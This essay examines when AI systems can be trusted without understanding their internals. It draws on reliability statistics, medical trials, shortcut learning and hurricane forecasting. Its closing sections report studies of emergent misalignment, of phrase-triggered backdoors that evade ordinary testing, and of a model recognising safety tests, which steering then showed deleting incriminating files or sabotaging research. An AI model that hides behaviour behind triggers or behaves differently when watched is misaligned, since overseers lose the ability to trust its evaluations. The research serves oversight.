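Researchers' predictions are best for individual units. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions of units, which another model used to distinguish passages that activated a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since most random text has nothing to do with a given unit's subject. More impressively, the descriptions were good enough to be used to write new passages that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Predicting what a whole model will do in a new situation is much harder. Lindsey and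 colleagues suspect, but can't guarantee, that mechanisms similar to the ones they traced operate in other prompts.

Experiments that change parts of a network give stronger evidence. Besides changing a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model sometimes chooses a rhyme before it begins a line of poetry. When they inserted a different planned word at the end of the previous line, the model ended the new line with that word in 70% of cases, in a sample of 25 poems. Often it rewrote the whole line to fit the word. Shone and Dunlap report that single units can steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need special training. However, people can control a model in these ways without understanding much about how it works.

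Knowledge of trained networks is most limited when it comes to rebuilding their parts. Tigges and colleagues switched off a unit and replaced its output with values that a model derived from the unit's written description. When the unit was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. That is a success on a demanding test, but only for one unit at a time. The features that stand in for Claude's units don't pass this test, because their parameters came from training rather than from a written description. No published account of how a large model translates a paragraph or finds a bug is comparable to the account of the clock network.

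These gaps matter most when researchers look for something dangerous and don't find it. Lindsey and colleagues write that, with luck, their methods might catch a hidden goal or a deceptive plan, but would very likely miss some of the calculations that matter for safety. A clean result should therefore reduce suspicion only slightly.

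## The case for trust without understanding

Nobody can explain in detail how a large model finds a bug, but programmers use models for this every day. They decide whether to trust a model mostly by how well it has done so far. Several philosophers think that a strong record can be a good reason for trust, and some think that insisting on an explanation can do harm.

Whether to trust something depends on what it will be used for. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026), an army fighting a war may have good reason to trust a highly lethal drone, while a peacekeeping force has no good reason to trust the same drone. Wood also separates performance trust, which is about whether something is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which is about whether it is sincere and ethical. Here, trusting a system means relying on it for a stated task under stated conditions. For example, a hospital might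 trust a program only to flag possible fractures in X-rays of adults' wrists, with a radiologist checking every image afterwards.

### Reliable processes

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs. This view, called reliabilism, explains why people could justifiably believe what they saw long before anyone knew what a retina does. A lucky guess isn't justified, because guesses are usually wrong.

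Durán applies the idea to algorithms and calls it computational reliabilism. He argues that we are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow its steps. A reliable algorithm tends to give true outputs over a suitable range of cases, so a good score to date is not enough. If 32 people each toss a coin to predict five football matches, one of them will probably get all five right, even though that coin is no more reliable than the others.

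Durán names three kinds of evidence for such a tendency.

1. Technical performance: developers have compared the outputs with real data, tried unfamiliar inputs and dealt with errors.
2. Scientific practice: the algorithm makes use of accepted concepts and theories, and experts in the subject helped to build it.
3. Social scrutiny: other researchers have tested the outputs, tried to replicate them and argued about them.

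To show why the first kind isn't enough, Durán uses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. Some showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police. Given one photograph from each group, the network picked out the supposed criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently detected a real difference between the two groups. But Durán argues that this is no reason to believe a face reveals a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network used nothing that researchers know about either.

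BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, is a better example. In 2020 researchers used it to identify an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other specialists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the researchers largely accepted the warning. Durán considers this kind of debate part of what makes an output worth believing.

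Durán's list makes reliabilism more plausible, but it also brings back some need for understanding. To check whether an algorithm uses accepted concepts, somebody has to know roughly what is in it. The makers of BenevolentAI knew because they had built in a graph that links diseases, genes and drugs. Nobody chose the concepts in a language model, so the evidence for its reliability has to come mainly from performance and scrutiny. He also admits he has no general rule for what to do when the kinds of evidence conflict.

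### Whether the record carries over

One objection is that a system's past record may not predict how it will perform in the future. Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, though reporters later found that IBM had exaggerated it. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried the program, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Those hospitals therefore couldn't rely on the American record alone, although the mismatch doesn't prove that the program was wrong.

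Philosophers call a more general version of this difficulty the generality problem. Suppose a program diagnoses a rash from a dark photograph of a child's foot. We could describe the process as "diagnosis by this program", which might be right 95% of the time, or as "diagnosis of children's rashes from dark photographs", which might be right 60% of the time. Reliabilism gives no rule for choosing between these descriptions. Stating the task and conditions helps, because a hospital can then ask for the program's record on cases like its own. But a narrower description leaves fewer past cases from which to judge reliability.

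The system itself may also change. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, discuss cases where an AI system gives a different answer to the same input after an update, and even expert users can't say why. Users had learned when to believe the old version and when to double-check it, and the update may have made those habits wrong without anybody noticing. Developers can't just stop updating, because the world changes and an old model gradually fits it less well. Announcing every small change wouldn't help either, since users would stop reading. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that developers set thresholds and tell users about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. That seems sensible, though somebody still has to identify those changes.

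### London's argument from medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London drew on cases like these to argue that doctors should not insist on explanations from AI systems.

He accepts that explanations are valuable where the theory behind them is nearly complete. A structural engineer can calculate what load a bridge will carry and explain why. Medical theories are much less complete. About nine in ten drugs that companies start to develop never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there, although researchers usually had a plausible explanation of why each should work.

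Treatments based on plausible theories have also hurt people. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people were developing cancer and dying more often than people who didn't get the supplements.

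London concludes that where theory is weak, careful testing matters more than explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate program because it is simpler, some patients will get worse diagnoses. He calls this preference "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of a benefit that makes up for the harm. But he doesn't think a high score alone justifies using a program. He argues that regulators should limit each system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it is accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Researchers should compare it with existing care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep checking it afterwards.

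*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability against this charge, partly because clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret to more accurate ones they can't. If doctors alone are right in 80% of cases and follow a 95% accurate program only half the time, they will be right in about 87.5%. They would do better with a 90% accurate program that they always followed. This is a good practical reason to build interpretable systems, but it depends on doctors' reluctance to use the uninterpretable ones, which might fade once they had seen good trial results.

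Drugs also differ from language models in ways that weaken the comparison. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, so old evidence about it still counts, and doctors give it for only a few purposes. A company may change a language model several times a year, and people use it for thousands of tasks that no trial has covered. London's argument therefore applies much better to a program that reads one kind of scan than to a general-purpose assistant.

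### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best support for London's warning about plausible mechanisms comes from cardiology. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with many extra heartbeats outside the normal rhythm were unusually likely to die suddenly. They had drugs that suppressed the extra beats and reasoned that these drugs should prevent sudden deaths. As NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) recounts, doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this basis. Many thought a trial would be unethical because it would deny some patients a treatment that, in their view, obviously worked.

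The sceptics' trial went ahead anyway, starting in June 1987 at 27 medical centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. It tested three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, on patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, but few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, they had recruited 2,309 people and found such a drug for 1,727 of them, according to *Preliminary report* (1989). Only these patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to keep taking the drug or get a placebo. Neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking.

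Every patient in the main trial had already responded to a drug in the way the theory required. Yet by April 1989, when the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide, 56 of the 730 patients taking either drug had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos. The final analysis covered slightly more patients, followed for ten months on average.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
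|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other deaths from heart disease | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% with the drugs and 3.5% without them, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

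The researchers continued testing moricizine in a second trial, with patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems, and stopped that one early too, in August 1991. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. Over the longer term, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from disturbed rhythms with the drug and 42 with the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) quotes the investigators' conclusion that this use of the drug was "not only ineffective but also harmful".

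When the researchers published the final results for encainide and flecainide, they still didn't know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths. They didn't need to know this to tell doctors to stop prescribing the drugs to such patients. This is the clearest example of London's point, because the deaths were better evidence about the drugs than the explanation of why they should help.

But the trial is also a warning about relying on a record. The drugs had an excellent record of suppressing extra beats, which were easy to measure, but what mattered was keeping people alive, and they were terrible at that. Doctors call the easy measure a surrogate endpoint. Test scores for AI systems are often surrogates too. Only a study of patients can show whether high marks on a medical exam, for instance, go together with healthier patients.

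### Opaque experts

London also points out that a doctor's judgement is opaque. An experienced doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with two other illnesses is often going beyond what any trial has tested. Colleagues can't inspect the doctor's thinking and may not reach the same decision. In the same year, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that demanding full transparency from algorithms applies a double standard. We ask a judge to give reasons for a sentence, not to describe the neural activity behind it, even though those reasons may leave out things that influenced the decision. Zerilli and colleagues thought that ordinary reasons like these should be enough from an algorithm too.

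They are right that opacity alone can't disqualify a machine, since it would disqualify every person too. But a person and a machine with equal scores don't necessarily deserve equal trust. As the driving test example showed, we can fill the gaps in a person's record from shared biology and long experience with other people. People are also accountable. A careless surgeon may be sued or lose their licence, and knowing this gives surgeons a reason to take care even in situations that no exam covered. A hospital can withdraw a program that makes mistakes, but the people who built, bought or used it answer for the harm.

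Wood suggests that these people should think of themselves as handlers, like those who work with dogs. A handler doesn't know how the dog's brain works, but remains responsible for what happens when they work together. Wood offers the comparison only as a starting point and acknowledges that machines differ from animals. It deals well with responsibility but less well with reliability, because people have known dogs for thousands of years and a dog's brain can't be replaced overnight, as a machine's software can.

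Machines are much easier to test than people. A program can work through thousands of cases in an afternoon, and the results apply to every identical copy. No hospital could examine a doctor that thoroughly. A long enough test record might therefore make up for our lack of background knowledge, and we can use statistics to estimate how long it would have to be.

### How long a clean record has to be

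If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails at least 1 time in 1,000, its chance of passing 3,000 trials in a row is at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So if a system passes 3,000 trials without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less often than 1 time in 1,000.

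To find the rule for any number of trials, we set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about −ln 0.05, which is 3.0. The highest failure rate that still fits the evidence is therefore about

p = 3/n

Thirty trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10, 300 support 1 in 100, and 3,000 support 1 in 1,000. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, we can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 630, and we would need about 4,750 trials in total, with no further failures, to claim 1 in 1,000.

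These numbers are manageable for many purposes, but not where a failure could kill hundreds of people. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 machines running day and night.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Observing one failure would take more than a million years of testing on average with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

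They also looked for ways to shorten the wait, such as fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the rate of improvement. When they applied this method to data from six programs, they found that just exposing the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail on 7 inputs in 10,000, and fail independently, they will fail together only about once in 2 million inputs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The same problem is likely to arise when one language model checks another, especially if both learned from much the same text.

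The 3/n rule depends on several assumptions, and language models strain all of them.

The failure rate has to stay the same. Butler and Finelli assume it does, and note that the problem is even harder if it doesn't. The rate may change when the model is updated or when people ask it to do different things.

The trials have to be independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and rephrases each one 100 times, the 3,000 answers may provide little more evidence than 30 would, and 30 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10.

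The trials also have to resemble real use. This assumption fails if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently when it does.

Finally, somebody has to notice every failure, because a wrong answer that looks right will go into the record as a success. Butler and Finelli remark that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

Bev Littlewood, who studied software reliability for decades, reached a similar conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Littlewood called the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". A system's record can support a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 or, with effort, 1 in 100,000. For anything close to 1 in a billion, engineers need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

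### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting comes much closer than most uses of AI to meeting these assumptions. Google DeepMind has trained a network to predict the paths and strength of hurricanes. Traditional models calculate the weather from the laws of physics, whereas the network learned its method from data. Forecasters publish its predictions before the outcome is known and can check them against the actual storm within five days.

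*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific better than any other publicly available model. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official path forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. It only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and a method that combines several models did better. In mid-October it was still ahead on storms' paths.

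The season's most striking success was the forecast for Hurricane Isaias, which reached land at Destin, Florida, in October. DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). The main physics-based systems forecast the storm to arrive too far west and at least a day too late.

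One storm proves little, and even a whole season is a small test. Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, reports 10 named storms in the Atlantic and 20 in the eastern Pacific. Forecasters make many predictions for each storm, but a model that misjudges the winds around a storm on Monday may well do so again on Tuesday. For rare, serious errors, the record is therefore closer to 30 trials than to thousands. Even if the model had made no disastrous forecast for any of those storms, we could conclude only that it makes one for fewer than about 1 storm in 10. The season was also atypical, because it coincided with one of the strongest El Niño events on record. The model did well the year before too, which adds to the evidence in its favor.

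Another AI model shows why we need to specify which task we trust a model to do. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storms' paths very well in 2025, but its predictions of their strength were less accurate than historical averages. A forecaster who trusted it on strength because it was good at predicting paths could have badly underestimated a dangerous hurricane. In August 2026 the model's developers introduced a correction that cut the error in strength to a third of its previous size when they tested it on the 2025 storms.

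Forecasters also limit the damage a bad prediction can do. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, says that the National Hurricane Center began using DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025. Its staff compare the model with others and don't follow every change in its predictions. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, the model had the smallest errors on the storm's path, but its predictions at first varied a lot from one run to the next. The official forecasts changed more gradually, which makes it easier for officials to plan an evacuation. Forecasters trust the model as one source of advice, and they can stop relying on it as soon as its results get worse.

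### Outputs that people can check

Sometimes we don't need a track record, because we can check the answer itself. If a stranger says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, we can multiply the two numbers in a few seconds, even though finding them takes some work. It doesn't matter whether the stranger used a clever method, guessed, or has been wrong about everything else.

Mathematical proofs can have the same advantage if someone writes them in a formal language such as Lean. A program called a proof checker then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It applies the same test whether a person or a network produced the proof. Readers have to trust the checker rather than a model with a trillion parameters, and the checker's core is small enough for experts to examine closely.

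In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Human readers can easily miss a wrong sign, especially in a long and otherwise convincing argument, but a proof checker would reject any step that depended on one. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proofs. For the rest, readers had to follow the argument themselves or rely on the model's record. The low number of withdrawals was weak evidence of a good record, because nobody could have read all the papers in a day.

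A proof checker tests only the statement it receives. Someone who wants a program that sorts lists might ask for a proof that its output is always in order. But a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. People therefore have to read the statement carefully, though it is usually far shorter than the proof.

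Much of what people ask AI systems to do has no such test. Nobody can prove that a summary includes everything important or that a business plan is wise. Checking a summary properly means reading the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

### What a mistake costs

When no check is available, the amount of testing we need depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a failure costs H and we accept an average loss of h per use, the failure rate must be below h/H. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 3H/h trials without a failure. If we accept an average loss of a penny per use, we need 3,000 such trials when a failure costs £10, and 3 billion when it costs £10 million.

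The case for trust without understanding is strong when mistakes can't do much harm, as when a shop uses a model to sort customers' emails and staff can move any it misfiles. It is also strong when people find out quickly and often whether the system was right, and circumstances stay stable enough for those results to remain relevant. Hurricane forecasters get quick feedback, and they limit the harm by comparing several models. When people can easily check each output, as with a formal proof, they hardly need the other conditions.

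If an AI agent can move a company's money, a few months without a visible mistake would be weak evidence that it is safe to leave alone. Its tasks change from week to week, and an error may not be found until the accounts are audited. By then the money may be gone.

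## When a good record is not enough

An agent that has handled a company's money for a few months has only a short record. Even a long record can mislead if it comes from conditions unlike those the system will face, or if the system gets its right answers by a method that will stop working. Better testing would have revealed the problem in some of the best-known cases. In others, people found it only by looking inside the system.

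### Shortcuts

In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those most at risk and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program produced rules that people could read, and one rule was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals knew this and usually sent patients with both straight to intensive care, so these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had learned from the same records, and nobody could tell whether it contained the same rule or others like it.

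In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to these records, which covered about 14,000 patients. They used a kind of model that gives each fact about a patient a score and adds up the scores, so a doctor can see what each fact contributes. It was about as accurate as the less readable methods they compared it with. It had also learned the asthma rule, but in this model a doctor could find the rule's score and remove it.

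Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on the available data for a reason that doesn't carry over to the intended use. More testing on old records would not have exposed the fault, because the rule was true in those records. The rule would have become dangerous only when hospitals used it to decide who got intensive care. A clinical trial could have revealed the fault, but only by harming asthma patients whom the program sent home. Reading the rule revealed the fault without harming anyone, although it took medical knowledge to recognize it.

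Testing did expose another medical shortcut. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the network gave the one with pneumonia the higher score about 93% of the time when the X-rays came from those institutions, but only about 82% of the time when they came from Indiana University.

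About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A program given only the source of each X-ray would therefore have scored about 86% on the combined test. Zech and colleagues found that a network could recognise the source almost perfectly. Heat maps suggested that it did this partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Heat maps can be misleading, as the experiments with random networks showed, but the results from Indiana were enough reason for a hospital to decide against the pneumonia network without them.

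Today's language models still take shortcuts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed. To take an invented example, a well-known riddle has a surgeon who says "I can't operate on this boy, he's my son", although the boy's father is dead. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone rewrites the riddle so that the surgeon is the father, a model may still answer "his mother". (The 8% is approximate, because another AI model sorted the errors.)

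Asking the original riddle a thousand times would never reveal this fault, but changing one detail might. Testers can catch a shortcut if they vary whatever it depends on, so they usually have to suspect the shortcut first.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Even without such a shortcut, a system can make a long series of correct moves while keeping poor track of its situation. For example, a game like Connect Four could have seven columns and 1,000 rows, with two players dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

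In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues used this game to explain why they distrusted such records. They then trained language models from scratch on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions, such as north or south-west. The models never saw a map. One was trained on the shortest routes between pairs of places, and another on routes that wandered at random.

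When given two places it had not seen together in training, the first model found the shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn picked at random, and the model had to continue from there.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, model trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, model trained on wandering |
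|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The first model's training routes were all shortest paths, so they included no examples of recovering from a wrong turn. A taxi company that tested the model only on open roads would have thought it excellent.

Vafa and colleagues found problems with the second model too. When they tried to draw the street map that its routes implied, they got streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional slips didn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the city's real map.

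Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a good map inside the second model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal numbers. For 99.6% of intersections, the reading was right at least nine times out of ten.

To check whether the model used this information, they changed the numbers to represent a different intersection, one turn away from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then usually chose the turn that led from the new intersection to the destination. The model also had a pattern that represents the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

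The model had trouble keeping track of its place on the map. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, much as the two units stored "dog", "apple" and "heart". Late in a long trip, when the destination is still far away, the pattern for the true intersection weakens and another can outweigh it. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at the other intersection but impossible at the true one. Such situations made up about 0.1% of training but more than 5% of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

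The model trained on shortest routes did have a much poorer map, even though it had the better record on ordinary trips. The same method gave reliable readings for only about 13% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues had earlier read the model's position correctly in 91% of cases with a different method, so how poor the map looks depends on the measure.

The detour test showed, without any knowledge of the mechanism, that nobody should use the first model where roads might close. But it was a poor guide to what had gone wrong in the second. Someone who thought the second model had no map might have started over, when some practice on long trips could have been enough to fix it.

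### Planets and the law of gravity

Predicting the positions of planets raises a similar question about what a model has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new systems.

They then trained it a little further, to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Newton's law says that the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

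F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

For one sample of solar systems, the search returned

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all of them wrong. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model relied on separate rules of thumb for separate tasks and not on one law.

This result is easy to overinterpret. The model didn't need forces to predict orbits, and neither did Johannes Kepler, who described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The test also measured how the model adapted to a new task, which is weaker evidence about how it did the old one.

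*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to a design choice. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated representation for each bin, so it had to learn from examples which bins were next to each other. After 20 billion tokens of training it had learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

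Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training, so that the network learned to correct its own mistakes. The information they could then read from its internal numbers depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. With only the latest two, they could read the force more accurately than the dimensions.

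The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the force-based one, so anyone choosing by record would have picked it. For undisturbed orbits, that would have been the right choice. But if a spacecraft fires its engine, an ellipse fitted to its earlier positions no longer gives the right path, while two positions recorded after the engine stops are enough to calculate the new path from the force. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they didn't test this, and finding a quantity inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

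A tester could settle the matter by simulating some engine firings. Knowing about the ellipses helps mainly because it suggests which test to run.

### One success and sixteen in a row

Even when conditions stay the same, a record can mislead if one good answer doesn't show how often the next will be bad. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a group only if at least three out of four people solved its original question.

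On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and small differences between models on a single try became large.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
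| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The best models did better because their errors clustered on particular questions. In one group of questions about spatial arrangement, a single question accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong answers from all 18 models, even though the researchers had checked it for ambiguity.

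Scattered errors and clustered errors call for different precautions. If a model gets a question right most of the time, a user can guard against scattered errors by asking it several times and taking the most common answer. This doesn't help with clustered errors, where the model always gets the same question wrong. On average, each kind of error caused about half of the shortfall.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so their figures don't show how often models fail at ordinary work. People aren't perfectly consistent either. The individuals who tried the original questions got 91% right, though they didn't answer each question 16 times.

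Repeating the questions and varying them slightly was enough to reveal all of this without looking inside a model, so inconsistency is the easiest of these faults to catch. It is harder to fix, because visual mistakes caused 73% of the wrong answers and more reasoning did little to reduce them. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate of consistent success rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on pictures.

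### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of one kind of task, and they would naturally test the result on that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how much such a test could miss. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them.

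The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers said that AIs should enslave people, and others recommended dangerous things to a bored user. The model gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a wider set. The original model gave no such answers to the selected questions. Betley and colleagues named the effect "emergent misalignment", using "emergent" to mean that nobody had trained the model to behave this way.

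*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) points out that the effect did not appear when the examples contained secure code or insecure code meant for teaching. So the faulty code alone cannot be the cause. It seems to matter that the examples showed an assistant harming someone who trusted it.

A broader set of questions was enough to reveal the problem. But Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular phrase, and those models gave the disturbing answers only when the phrase was present. A tester who didn't know the phrase could have asked thousands of ordinary questions and collected a clean record. The 3/n rule would then have been falsely reassuring, because the tests did not resemble the conditions under which the models failed.

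Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare its features before and after fine-tuning. Several features that represent disreputable characters had become more active, and they called the most influential one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a fine-tuned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples also undid most of the damage.

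This suggests why the effect spread so far. The original model had already learned from its training text how unpleasant characters talk. Fine-tuning it on insecure code apparently made it imitate one, so it did not have to learn each kind of bad answer separately.

Developers can now check such features after any fine-tuning, without guessing which question will produce a bad answer. The check could still miss a model that gives bad answers only when it sees a secret phrase, if the feature stays inactive until the phrase appears. To catch such a model, developers would need to find a trace that is always present, perhaps in the parameters.

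### Models that recognise a test

All of this testing assumes that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a safety test unreliable. The model may behave differently during the test, just as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera.

Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and described it in the system card, the report it publishes with a new model. In 100 artificial situations, the model had a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. It did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80 it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

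More tests of the same kind could not settle the question, so Anthropic's researchers tried more than one way to reduce the awareness from inside.

1. They gave the model the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and recorded its internal numbers at the end.
2. They did the same with "real" in place of "fictional".
3. They subtracted the second set of numbers from the first. The difference is a direction that should represent "fictional rather than real".
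4. While the model worked through the 100 situations, they pushed its internal numbers the opposite way at every token.

They tried four directions made from pairs of texts like these, and ten more from autoencoder features, including one for fake or suspicious content. All 14 made the model mention tests less often. The model misbehaved in 0% to 5% of the situations with most of them, and in 8% to 9% with the most effective. In one situation, it had refused to delete incriminating files and had not mentioned a test, but after the change it deleted them. Awareness of being tested may therefore have affected the model's behavior even when the model wrote nothing about it.

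Even then, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same situations. In tests of whether it would sabotage research, reducing the awareness raised the rate from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for the older model. In tests about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero.

#### Did the intervention change something else?

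The researchers may have changed more than the model's awareness of tests. To check, they shifted its internal numbers by the same amount along ten randomly chosen features, and it never misbehaved. A disturbance of that size is therefore not enough by itself to cause misbehavior, but a direction that carries awareness may also carry something else.

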